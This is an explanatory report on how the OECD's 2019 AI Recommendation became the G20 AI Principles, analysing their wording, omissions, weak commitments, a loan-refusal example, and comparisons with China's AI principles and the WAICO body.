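# The 2019 G20 AI Principles: From the OECD Recommendation to the G20

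## How the OECD's AI principles reached the G20

The G20 AI Principles are a short, non-binding text on artificial intelligence (AI) that ministers from the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies, agreed in Tsukuba, Japan, in June 2019. The text contains five principles for the people and organisations that build and use AI, and five recommendations to governments. Ministers annexed it to the G20's *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019), the "Tsukuba statement" of 9 June. G20 leaders welcomed the text at their Osaka summit on 28 and 29 June.

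Nearly all of the G20 wording came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had adopted a Recommendation on AI on 22 May, eighteen days before the Tsukuba statement. The episode is of interest mainly because China and Russia, which do not belong to the OECD and had not signed its Recommendation, accepted the G20 version. *Step by step, world leaders strive to find consensus on AI development* (Science|Business, 2019) described the leaders' text as bland but called it remarkable that Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump had approved the same one.

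### Two organisations, two kinds of promise

The OECD is a treaty organisation in Paris, founded in 1961, with a permanent staff that produces economic analysis, statistics and policy standards. It had 36 member countries in 2019. At a session in Berlin that November, Audrey Plonk, who headed its digital economy policy division, described them all as "market economies and democracies" (Internet Governance Forum, *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence*, 2019, live captions). Delegates from the member governments sit on its committees and draft its standards. The relevant committee for AI was the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, which also handles privacy and digital security.

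The G20 is much less formal than the OECD, with no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 had brought large emerging economies such as China, Russia and India into talks previously limited to the G7, the group of seven rich democracies. In 2019 its members were nineteen countries and the European Union. The country that holds the presidency each year sets the agenda and chairs the talks, and the members work by consensus.

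Neither organisation's AI text is legally binding, but the OECD's carries more weight than the G20's. The OECD's governing Council can pass Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, but it issued its AI principles as a Recommendation, which creates no legal duty. The notes printed with the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) say that Recommendations have "great moral force". The OECD expects Adherents, the governments that have formally accepted a Recommendation, to do their utmost to implement it in full. Members that do not intend to do so usually abstain, so other governments can take adherence as a sign of intent. Andrew Wyckoff, then the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, told Science|Business that the AI Recommendation was "a political commitment, with moral suasion". The Council also instructed the OECD's digital committee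 to write practical guidance on the Recommendation and to report on its implementation within five years.

The G20 has no equivalent system. Governments do not formally adhere to a ministerial statement, and in this case ministers neither gave a committee the job of following up nor scheduled a review. They included the word "non-binding" in the Tsukuba statement. They agreed to strive for international cooperation and to share information, for example through the G20 Repository of Digital Policies, which Argentina had set up during its 2018 presidency.

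### From Takamatsu to the OECD Council

A Japanese proposal preceded the OECD text. On 29 and 30 April 2016, Japan hosted the G7's information and communications technology ministers in Takamatsu and proposed that the group start an international discussion of principles for AI research and development. It circulated a draft list of eight: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who chaired the G7 working group that year, later explained each principle in *Developments in the International Discussion of AI Principles* (2022, in Japanese). Controllability, for instance, meant that humans should be able to control networked AI systems, and user assistance meant that AI systems should help users and give them suitable opportunities to choose.

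At the Internet Governance Forum, Makiko Yamada, who was in charge of the 2016 discussion and had become a vice-minister by 2019, compared this list with the OECD's finished work and called it "not bad for the first trial". Her judgment seems fair, since transparency, security, safety and accountability all reappear in the headings of the OECD's five principles. Privacy is one item in a longer list of values, and the closest match for controllability is a phrase about "capacity for human determination". The OECD's first principle, on inclusive growth and well-being, has no counterpart among the eight. The OECD also addressed a wider audience. Japan had drafted its list for researchers and developers, while the OECD's principles were for "AI actors", everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's life cycle, including those who only deploy or operate it.

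Japan also encouraged the OECD to take up the subject, according to Karine Perset, an OECD official who worked on the principles. The OECD held a Technology Foresight Forum on AI in November 2016 and a conference called "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies" in Paris in October 2017. The conference had the support of Japan's communications ministry and drew more than 300 experts and policy makers. In Perset's account, these events produced a fairly broad consensus that governments needed high-level principles. *OECD Work on Implementing Trustworthy AI* (OECD, 2021) traces the organisation's whole mandate on AI to Japan's G7 presidency. The G7 continued to discuss AI under its next two chairs. Ministers adopted the phrase "human-centric AI" in Italy in 2017, and leaders agreed a common vision for AI in Canada in 2018.

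In May 2018 the Committee on Digital Economy Policy decided to form an expert group to work out what such principles might contain. The AI Group of experts at the OECD, or AIGO, had more than 50 members, drawn from about 20 governments and from business, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. The European Commission and UNESCO also took part. It met four times:

- in Paris in September 2018
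- in Paris again in November 2018
- at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019
- in Dubai in February 2019, during the World Government Summit

At the start, it was not clear that the process would lead to a formal instrument. In October 2018, after the first meeting, *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), a slide deck for parliamentarians, still had a question mark after "OECD Council Recommendation on AI".

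The expert group, AIGO, proposed principles, a common understanding of what an AI system is, and a description of the stages in such a system's life. Governments, working through the committee, then drafted a Recommendation from AIGO's final paper and consulted other OECD bodies. "Every word was scrutinised," a US official told Science|Business, but participants did not always agree afterwards on what the words meant. Some thought that holding organisations "accountable" could apply to companies that sell faulty AI software. Others who had been in the same meetings said the drafters would have written "liable" if they had meant that.

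The committee approved the final draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, six months after AIGO first met. The OECD Council adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May. All 36 members signed, as did the non-members Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. In *The OECD Network of Experts on AI* (2020), Adam Murray, a US delegate to the digital committee, called the adoption "a watershed moment" because governments had never before agreed on common principles for AI, though he added that in a sense this had been the easy part.

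### Why Japan took the text to the G20

Japan held the G20 presidency for the first time in 2019 and had been preparing material on AI for three years. Its communications ministry had published draft guidelines for AI development in July 2017 and draft principles for AI use in August 2018. In March 2019 the Cabinet Office added the "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI", which Japan intended as a contribution to the international debate. The idea underlying all of these documents was "Society 5.0", the government's name for a future society that uses digital technology to combine economic growth with solutions to social problems such as ageing.

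In a paper drafted in May 2019, *The G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy and the Direction Thereafter* (in Japanese), the ministry explained why it was going to the G20. Officials wrote that Japan had started the international discussion of AI at Takamatsu and had since led it in the G7 and the OECD. The G20 was about to take up AI for the first time, and they saw great significance in Japan's leading the debate beyond those two groups. They also wanted shared principles to make AI more acceptable to the public, and so help it spread, without restricting its development. This reasoning supports promoting AI as much as restraining it, which may explain why the project could appeal to governments that agreed on little else.

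At the signing ceremony on 22 May, Japan's representative, Vice-Minister Watanabe, said that Japan wanted to deepen the G20's discussion of AI on the basis of the new Recommendation (Permanent Delegation of Japan to the OECD, *OECD recommendation on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, 2019). The G20 principles followed only eighteen days after the Recommendation, but Japan had a stable text to work with for almost three months before ministers met in Tsukuba, because the OECD's committee had settled its final draft in mid-March.

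It is less clear why Japan, which held the G20 presidency, put forward the OECD's text instead of its own Social Principles. One likely reason is that most G20 countries already backed the OECD's text. Eleven of the G20's nineteen countries were OECD members, and Argentina and Brazil had signed as non-members, which left only six to persuade: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Another likely reason is that, according to Science|Business, governments regarded the OECD as a relatively neutral forum of experts.

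Little of the negotiation is on the public record. The work took place in the G20's Digital Economy Task Force, a group of officials that Iida co-chaired. The task force prepared the language for both the ministers and the leaders, according to GPAI's *Yoichi Iida*, a profile by the Global Partnership on AI. The fullest press account, again from Science|Business, rests largely on unnamed participants. They said that senior Japanese officials travelled the world to line up support, and that Japan acted as a broker between two camps. The United States and China both stressed economic growth and national autonomy, while the EU and Canada wanted international coordination to protect privacy and social solidarity.

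These participants disclosed only one change of wording. An earlier draft described the G20 principles as "based on" the OECD's work, much as Watanabe had put it in May. This became "drawn from" in the final text because China, Russia and other G20 members outside the OECD did not want to appear to endorse an OECD statement.

At the Internet Governance Forum, Iida thanked the United States for its "very strong support" in the G20 talks and said that reaching agreement with the Chinese government too had been "very impressive" for him personally. He did not say what the Chinese side had asked for or what, if anything, it got in return. When Perset called the two sets of principles similar, he corrected her, saying they were identical. The principles themselves are very nearly identical, but the way the G20 introduced them differs more.

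### Tsukuba, then Osaka

The ministers met on 8 and 9 June, in the first G20 meeting to bring trade and digital ministers together. Three Japanese ministers chaired it. On the opening day, The Japan Times reported that attention was on whether the ministers could agree on the OECD's AI principles, since China and Russia had not signed them. But the newspaper expected the worst difficulties to be over other issues, especially trade.

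AI came up on the afternoon of the first day. Iida summarised the discussion a month later in *Results of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting and the Osaka Summit* (2019, in Japanese). Many countries spoke of AI's promise for their economies, and several described how they were already using it or asked for more education in the subject. Developing countries were more worried, fearing that AI would eliminate jobs and widen inequality. One participant also said that the principles would matter only if governments carried them out. In the statement that followed, the ministers committed themselves to "a human-centered approach to AI", guided by the principles in the annex. They did not formally define the phrase, which broadly means AI that people develop and use for human benefit and with respect for human rights.

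The leaders met in Osaka almost three weeks later and adopted the main points of the ministers' text. In paragraph 12 of the *G20 Osaka Leaders' Declaration* (2019), they committed to the same human-centred approach and welcomed the "non-binding G20 AI Principles", which were drawn from the OECD Recommendation. They also welcomed the Tsukuba statement as a whole in paragraph 8.

Many later accounts treat these steps as a single event. Even Wyckoff's *Approaches to AI Regulation and Global Governance* (2023) describes the principles as "adopted at 2019 Osaka Summit". More accurately, ministers agreed the principles at Tsukuba and leaders welcomed them at Osaka. The distinction matters because the leaders used a stronger verb elsewhere in the Osaka declaration. In paragraph 13, directly after the passage on AI, they "endorse" a set of G20 principles on infrastructure investment as their "common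 strategic direction and high aspiration", language they did not use for the AI principles.

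## What the G20 text says and what it left out

The G20 AI Principles take up less than four pages at the end of the Tsukuba statement. In the opening sentence, the G20 "supports" the five principles in Section 1 and "takes note of" the five recommendations in Section 2. These ten items match the OECD's May 2019 text word for word, apart from American spelling and a few hyphens and commas. The G20 removed most of the material around them, which is where the important differences are.

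### The five principles

Principle 1.1, on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, applies to all "stakeholders", by which the OECD means all people and organisations that work with AI systems or are affected by them, including ordinary members of the public. They should pursue outcomes that benefit people and the planet, such as enhancing creativity, including underrepresented groups, reducing inequality and protecting the environment. This is the vaguest of the five principles, and almost any company could claim to follow it.

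The remaining principles concern AI actors and their systems. Under principle 1.2, on human-centred values and fairness, AI actors should uphold human rights, democratic values and the rule of law throughout a system's life. The eleven examples include freedom, dignity, privacy, non-discrimination and internationally recognised labour rights. AI actors should also put safeguards in place. The only example is "capacity for human determination", which presumably means that a person can make or overturn a decision. Neither organisation's text explains that phrase or defines "democratic values", a term that governments as different as Canada's and China's accepted.

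Principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, is more specific. AI actors should provide "meaningful information" for four purposes:

- to foster a general understanding of AI systems
- to make people aware when they are dealing with one, including at work
- to enable anyone affected by a system to understand its outcome
- to enable anyone adversely affected to challenge that outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it

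Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, calls for AI systems to function appropriately and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, under foreseeable misuse or in other adverse conditions. AI actors should ensure "traceability", which means keeping track of the data, processes and decisions behind a system so that someone can later investigate its results. They should also manage risks continuously, including risks to privacy and the risk of bias.

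Principle 1.5, on accountability, is a single sentence stating that AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles. It does not name an authority they would have to answer to.

### The recommendations to governments

Section 2 is mostly about helping AI develop and spread. Governments should consider long-term public investment in research, including research on AI's social, legal and ethical implications, and encourage private investment (2.1). They should foster the infrastructure AI needs and consider ways of sharing data safely, such as data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of others (2.2). They should ease the move from research to deployment, for instance by letting developers test systems in controlled conditions, and review their regulations "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy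 AI" (2.3).

Under Recommendation 2.4, governments should equip people with the skills to use AI. They should also ensure a "fair transition" for workers as employers adopt AI, through training, support for people who lose their jobs, and "social dialogue" (consultation and negotiation with employers and unions). Governments should aim to see that the benefits of AI are "broadly and fairly shared".

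In Recommendation 2.5, on international cooperation, the G20 kept two provisions that it might have been expected to cut. The first says governments should work together "in the OECD and other global and regional fora" to share knowledge about AI. The members outside the OECD had objected to describing the principles as "based on" its work, but they left its name in this clause, ahead of all other forums. The second says governments should encourage internationally comparable metrics for AI research, development and deployment, and gather evidence "to assess progress in the implementation of these principles", although the ministers gave nobody the job of measuring that progress.

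### What the G20 removed

The OECD's ten items were part of a formal instrument that also contained a preamble, definitions, and instructions to the OECD's own committee. The G20 adopted the items but left out almost all of the rest.

| | OECD Recommendation, May 2019 | G20 AI Principles, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten items | Five principles and five recommendations | The same, with small changes of spelling and punctuation |
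| Status of the principles | The Council "recommends" that Adherents promote and implement them, and "calls on" AI actors to do the same | The G20 "supports" them |
| Status of the recommendations to governments | The Council "recommends" that Adherents implement them | The G20 "takes note of" them |
| Definitions | Five terms, including "AI system" and "AI actors" | None |
| How the principles relate | They are complementary, and readers should consider them as a whole | No provision |
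| Small firms | Special attention across all five recommendations | Not in the annex, but in paragraph 17 of the Tsukuba statement |
| Existing law | The preamble lists areas of law that already apply to AI | No provision in the annex |
| Follow-up | Practical guidance, a forum for exchanging experience, and a report within five years | None |

Without the OECD's definitions, the scope of the G20 text is uncertain. The OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, which is broad enough to include some fairly simple software. A G20 government could accept all ten items and still maintain that a particular product was not AI, or that a company using it was not an "AI actor". A footnote states that the annex "draws from" the OECD's work, so a reader can look up the OECD's meanings, but the ministers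 did not adopt them. The OECD's later *Examples of AI* (2020), a report on what G20 countries were doing about the principles, has an annex on key terms that covers AI systems, their life cycle and the actors involved.

The lack of a follow-up requirement probably mattered more. The OECD's committee had to return to the Recommendation whether or not governments were still interested in it, and the OECD (2024) assessed how far Adherents had implemented it and whether it was still relevant.

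### "Supports" and "takes note of"

Governments often settle disagreements over a text by choosing a weaker verb, and "takes note of" is among the weakest. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001), an official ruling on their use at the United Nations, describes both terms as neutral, signifying "neither approval nor disapproval". The ruling does not apply to the G20, but every G20 country is also a UN member and its diplomats know the convention. The ministers' own summary of the annex, in paragraph 19 of the Tsukuba statement, fits that neutral reading, since it calls Section 2 "guidance for consideration by policy makers".

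"Supports" expresses approval, but it is doubtful that it also amounts to a promise. Researchers at the University of Toronto track how well governments keep their summit promises. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) contains their rules for deciding what counts as a commitment. "Endorse" counts, while "welcome" and "note" do not. Supporting an institution's work also counts, but supporting the "principles" of an institution or initiative expressly does not. By these rules, the G20 did not commit itself to either section of the annex, and the leaders' welcome at Osaka added no commitment.

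The group's count for Osaka is consistent with this. Warren (2019), in *The 2019 G20 Osaka Summit Commitments*, identified 143 commitments, six of them on digitalisation. One of the six is the leaders' promise of "a human-centered approach to AI". Warren put the rest of that sentence, which welcomes the AI principles, in square brackets and did not count it separately, but did count the leaders' endorsement of the infrastructure principles as a separate commitment.

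With this choice of verbs, the G20's governments approved of the section on how AI actors should behave but stayed neutral on the section on what governments should do. The first section also covers government bodies that use AI, such as a tax office or police force, because they are AI actors under the OECD's definition. There is no public explanation of the choice. Section 2 deals with spending, regulation and labour policy, on which governments tend to guard their independence, and it also names the OECD as a place to cooperate. Either could have been enough to make some members withhold approval.

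Many readers missed the distinction. In Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the competition lawyer Jay Modrall described the ministers as "endorsing" both the OECD's principles and its Recommendation. The OECD itself wrote in a 2024 report that the leaders endorsed the G20 principles.

International trade union bodies made the same mistake about a fair transition for workers. In ITUC/TUAC (2019), a joint assessment of the Osaka summit, the International Trade Union Confederation and the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD welcomed the principles as "an important outcome to track". They liked the safeguards on transparency, robustness and accountability, and the policies to share productivity gains and ensure a fair transition. They regretted that the leaders' declaration left out fair transitions, which they believed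 the G20 AI Principles had endorsed. But the fair transition is in recommendation 2.4, which the G20 had only taken note of. Labour rights, another of the unions' concerns, had stronger G20 support because they appear in principle 1.2.

The unions also complained that the G20's labour group had not been involved in the process leading up to Tsukuba. By contrast, trade unionists had sat on the OECD expert group that proposed the principles.

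### What the ministers wanted the principles for

The Tsukuba statement has four paragraphs on AI, numbered 17 to 20. In paragraph 17, the G20 sets out to provide "an enabling environment for human-centered AI that promotes innovation and investment". The ministers single out start-ups and smaller firms, for which adopting AI is disproportionately expensive. This partly makes up for the annex's omission of the OECD's clause on small and medium-sized enterprises. Paragraph 18 covers possible benefits of AI, including better working conditions, progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and opportunities for women, girls and vulnerable groups.

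The risks come third, in paragraph 19, which mentions changes in the labour market, privacy, security, "ethical issues", new digital divides and the need to build skills and capacity. The ministers write that the human-centred approach is meant to "foster public trust and confidence in AI technologies and fully realize their potential". On this reasoning, people will not use AI they do not trust, so safeguards support growth as well as protecting the public. In paragraph 20, members also recognise the need to keep promoting the protection of personal data, "consistent with applicable frameworks".

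The OECD had already made this argument in its preamble, where it wrote of "turning AI trustworthiness into a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". But the OECD also listed AI's implications for democracy and human rights among its reasons for acting, and cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Paragraphs 17 to 20 of the G20 text mention neither democracy nor human rights. In the G20's material on AI, those words appear only in the annex, in wording taken from the OECD.

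The OECD's preamble also noted that some existing laws already apply to AI, including those on human rights, consumer protection, personal data and competition. The G20 put more weight on adapting the rules. The paragraph of the Osaka declaration that welcomes the AI principles also supports "innovative as well as agile, flexible" regulation, including regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try out products under a regulator's supervision. ITUC and TUAC objected that this kind of language favoured adjusting existing rules over applying them.

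### A refused loan

Suppose that a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications and turns an applicant down because of the system's score. OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* uses credit scoring as an example of an AI system. Such a system combines data about the borrower with rules that people have set, and produces a score for approving or denying the loan. The bank is an AI actor because it deploys the system, even if it bought the software from another company.

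Under principle 1.3, the bank should tell the applicant that she is dealing with an AI system and give her enough information to understand the refusal. Because the decision went against her, it should also explain plainly which factors counted, such as a short credit history or a missed payment, and how they led to the result, so that she can contest it. If the missed payment was somebody else's, she could then point out the error. The bank will find this much easier if it has followed principle 1.4 and kept track of its data and decisions.

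However, principle 1.3 sets no deadline for the explanation and does not specify who should hear the applicant's challenge. The bank does not have to have an employee review the case again, unless one reads that requirement into the "capacity for human determination" in principle 1.2. It also does not have to reverse a decision based on a mistake, although it would be hard to call a system with the wrong data "robust".

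The government has committed to very little. It has supported principle 1.3 and taken note of a recommendation to review its regulations, "as appropriate", to encourage innovation and competition. Neither commits it to giving borrowers a legal right to an explanation. A government that is also an Adherent to the OECD Recommendation has gone further, because the OECD expects it to promote and implement the principle and monitors whether it does. That puts some pressure on the government, but the applicant cannot invoke the Recommendation against the bank.

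If neither the bank nor the government acts, the G20 text gives her no remedy. She can quote it in a letter to the bank or a member of parliament, but she needs national law for anything stronger. In the United Kingdom, for example, *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the data protection regulator (ICO), refers to a right to object and a right to obtain human intervention. It adds that organisations must still meet the transparency requirements when a person takes part in the decision. European data protection law contained such rights before the G20 adopted its AI principles.

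### Criticisms of the wording

The bank in this example could probably claim to have followed principle 1.3 even if it had sent the applicant only two lines. The information need only be "appropriate to the context", and the bank could argue that a small loan did not call for more. The principle also asks only for information "consistent with the state of art", so a bank with a very complex model could say that nobody knew how to explain it better. Four of the five principles contain both qualifications, and the exception, principle 1.1, is too general to need them. In Section 2, "as appropriate" occurs four times. These qualifications make it very difficult to show that anyone has breached the text.

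Regulators reasonably answer part of this criticism by saying that people need different explanations for different purposes. The ICO, the UK regulator, writes in *the principles to follow* that there is "no one-size-fits-all approach to explaining AI-assisted decisions". An article by OSFI, a Canadian banking supervisor, *Why the biggest AI challenge may be explaining what it does*, quotes David Palmer making the same point about credit, that an expert reviewing a model independently may need a different explanation from a consumer who has been refused a loan. A rule requiring one form of explanation would serve one of them badly.

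This justifies a qualifier, but a qualifier works best when somebody has the authority to apply it. A national regulator can decide that two lines were not appropriate and order the bank to do better. Under the G20 text, the bank effectively decides for itself what is appropriate in its context. The G20 did not weaken the principles themselves, since the OECD used exactly the same qualifiers, but the OECD at least told a committee to work out practical guidance.

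In defence of such texts, Modrall wrote in June 2019 that the OECD's principles were general and non-binding, but that those on transparency, explainability and accountability "lend themselves to being incorporated into new laws or regulations". Later evidence partly supports him. *AI Transparency and Explainability* (Giardini and Fischer, 2024) compared AI rules around the world that correspond to principle 1.3 and found that governments with the same concerns had chosen different requirements. So the principle was definite enough for lawmakers to use, but too loose to make their laws consistent with each other.

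Another weakness is that the principles can easily conflict but have no order of priority. To find out whether its system discriminates against an ethnic minority, the bank may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which is in tension with their privacy. If it explains its scoring in full, some applicants may learn to manipulate the score. Nothing in the annex helps the bank to choose. The OECD's text was only slightly better. Its statement that the principles are complementary would at least count against a bank that cited privacy as a reason never to test for bias, but the G20 dropped that statement. A fixed ranking would probably be worse, since the right balance for a loan may be wrong for a medical diagnosis, and legislatures and courts are used to weighing such things. Still, the lack of one again leaves the difficult decisions to national law.

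The annex also never mentions some subjects, most obviously military AI and catastrophic risk. Principle 1.4 could partly cover these. A system that helped a user cause mass casualties would pose an "unreasonable safety risk" under foreseeable misuse, and a system that its operators could no longer control would not be functioning "appropriately". But the principle fits weapons poorly, because a weapon that works as intended still kills people. And the text does not call for stricter treatment of the most dangerous systems, so the same sentence covers credit scoring and systems that could endanger millions.

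The setting partly explains the omission. Trade and digital economy ministers, who had no responsibility for defence, were adopting the work of an economic organisation. They did address security elsewhere in the Tsukuba statement, where they promised to fight terrorists' use of the internet, but that reaffirmed an earlier G20 commitment, and the G20 had no agreed principles on AI to build on. Limits on military AI would have been far harder to agree on than anything in the annex, and because the G20 works by consensus, a single refusal could have blocked the whole text.

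The main argument for the general wording is that a more demanding text would probably have had fewer governments behind it, and the OECD already had a text of that kind. The argument is strong for 2019, because members that could not accept the words "based on" were unlikely to accept a ranking of values or a list of forbidden uses.

Another argument for general wording is that it lasts longer. The OECD said it wanted a standard "sufficiently flexible to stand the test of time", and the ten headings do not depend on any particular technology. Even so, the OECD had to change its text within five years. According to *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*, it refined its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and made further revisions in May 2024, in response to general-purpose and generative AI. The G20's annex had no definition that could go out of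 date, but the ministers had not provided for revising the annex.

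## What China and other non-OECD members accepted

Eight of the G20's nineteen countries were outside the OECD in June 2019. Argentina and Brazil had already signed the OECD Recommendation, so the G20 text added China and India, the world's two most populous countries, along with Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. But joining a G20 consensus required much less of these six countries than signing the Recommendation would have.

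### Adherence and consensus

A non-member adheres to the Recommendation by a formal act, and the OECD then lists it by name as an Adherent. In its May 2019 announcement, which appears in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD described the signatories as "agreeing to uphold international standards". An OECD committee then monitors what they do. Its main tool, according to OECD (2024), is a survey in which officials in each participating government report their new AI policies twice a year. The OECD publishes the answers in a database, and the committee draws on them when it reports to the OECD Council. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, including 850 from Adherents and the European Union.

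The monitoring is fairly light, since governments describe their own policies and face no penalty for a poor record. It will also become less frequent. Under the current Recommendation, the committee must report to the OECD Council within five years of the latest revision, and then only once every ten years.

Joining a G20 consensus involves even less, since a government only has to refrain from blocking the text and signs nothing that it would later have to withdraw from. In 2020, when Saudi Arabia held the presidency, the G20's digital task force asked members for examples of policies that supported the principles. According to the OECD's *Examples of AI National Policies* (2020), each government could choose up to two policies, including ones that advanced a principle without being designed to, so it could list something it would have done anyway.

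Non-members can adhere to the Recommendation at any time, and the OECD Council invites them to. As of December 2023, eight had done so: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. None of the six G20 newcomers was among them. The European Union had brought the total number of Adherents to 47 by May 2024 (OECD, 2024). In June 2025, Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) reported that Saudi Arabia had become one of ten non-member Adherents. That should make 48 in total, although the OECD overview of the principles still gives 47. The other five newcomers, China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, appear to have supported the principles only through the G20.

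### China's principles beside the G20's

China published its own AI principles on 17 June 2019, eight days after the Tsukuba statement. An expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology wrote them, and DigiChina, a Stanford University project, provides an English version in *Translation* (2019). The committee had probably done most of its drafting before the G20 ministers met, because eight days is very little time to write a national document.

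A second Chinese text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (October 2023), is a foreign policy statement addressed to all countries. It covers relations between states as well as the conduct of developers. The table compares both Chinese texts with the annex that the G20 (2019) adopted.

| | G20 AI Principles, June 2019 | China's principles, June 2019 | China's initiative, October 2023 |
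|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | AI actors should respect them throughout a system's life | Respect for human rights is a premise of AI development, alongside "societal security" | Respect for "the rights and interests of humanity", alongside "social security" |
| Democratic values | AI actors should respect them | No mention | "Democracy" is one of humanity's six "common values" |
| Fairness | Non-discrimination, equality, diversity and social justice | Eliminate bias in data, algorithms, products and their use | Avoid bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender; equal rights for all countries |
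| Safety | No "unreasonable safety risk"; traceability; continuous risk management | Robustness, resistance to tampering and security assessment; traceability "gradually" | Testing and assessment based on levels of risk |
| Human control | "Capacity for human determination", as an example of a safeguard | AI should be "controllable" | AI should always remain "under human control" |
| Sovereignty | No mention | Full respect for each country's principles and practices | Respect for national sovereignty and laws; no interference in internal affairs |

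The Chinese texts overlap most with the G20 Principles on fairness and safety, and they are more specific about bias. The expert committee named the stages at which bias can enter a system, and the foreign ministry named the grounds on which a system should not discriminate. The 2023 initiative also covers two subjects that the G20 annex omits. China called for stricter management of riskier systems and asked all countries, especially major ones, to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI.

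Human control is also more prominent in the Chinese texts. "Controllable" is close to "controllability" in Japan's 2016 list. The Chinese wording concerns people's control over AI in general, whereas the G20's "capacity for human determination" is a safeguard for values such as dignity and autonomy. An individual who wants a person to reconsider a machine's decision can therefore more easily rely on the G20 wording.

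The Chinese texts offer individuals less in other ways. The expert committee recognised a right to know and a right to choose, and wanted people to be able to withdraw permission to use their data. But neither text has an equivalent of the G20 provision on helping people challenge AI decisions that harm them. A refused loan applicant could cite the Chinese principles to ask how the bank had used her data, but would find nothing in them about contesting the refusal. Neither text mentions labour rights, although the G20 annex does.

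The main difference on human rights is that the Chinese committee's 2019 text pairs them with security, while the G20 annex does not. The committee made AI development conditional on both "safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights", without indicating which should prevail if they conflict. By 2023 the reference to human rights had become "the rights and interests of humanity", which sounds more like something people hold collectively. That change may be an accident of translation, since the first English version came from Stanford and the second from the Chinese government.

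### What "democratic values" could mean

China's expert committee left out democratic values days after China had accepted the phrase at Tsukuba. In its 2023 initiative, the foreign ministry listed democracy with peace, development, equity, justice and freedom. But it also maintained that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI regardless of their "social system", and it opposed using AI to intervene in other countries' social systems. The ministry thus treated democracy as a value that every government can claim to share, and ruled out using it to judge between political systems.

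China could accept the G20's reference to "democratic values" without conceding anything about one-party rule, because its constitution already describes the country as a "people's democratic dictatorship". In Canada or Germany, most readers would take the phrase to include competitive elections, a free press and courts that can rule against the government. Neither the OECD nor the G20 chose between these meanings, and the G20 probably could not have agreed on one.

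The same difficulty arises with the OECD Recommendation. Saudi Arabia, a monarchy without national elections, adhered to it a year after the OECD had made "democratic values" more prominent by moving the phrase into the heading of principle 1.2. Under the revised principle, AI actors should also address misinformation while respecting freedom of expression. Saudi Gazette's report of the Saudi decision mentions innovation and trust but omits human rights and democratic values, though the OECD's own summary of the Recommendation's aims includes all four. So even formal adherence, with a committee following up, does not require a government to accept most OECD members' understanding of "democratic values".

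### Sovereignty and new institutions

China departs furthest from the G20 annex on sovereignty. In 2019 sovereignty was a single clause about respecting each country's practices, but by 2023 it had become a main theme. China said that companies supplying AI abroad should obey local law, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or spread disinformation. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It did not name the United States, but American restrictions on chip exports to China are the obvious target.

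Neither China's 2019 principles nor its 2023 initiative cites the G20 AI Principles. A citation would be most natural in these two texts, but other Chinese official documents may contain one, since the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of its positions, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, contains at least seven papers. In later documents, Chinese officials have appealed to agreements made at the United Nations. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, translated in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, refers to the UN's Global Digital Compact. That September, in a statement at the UN, the Ministry promised to help implement the Compact and a General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity.

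In 2023 China also supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. By November China's legislature had ratified the agreement and the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026).

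WAICO's stated work is mostly practical and includes training, joint research and matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it. Analysts cited in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) described it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standards project in China, compares it with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments that partnered with the OECD in 2024 to put the OECD's principles into practice.

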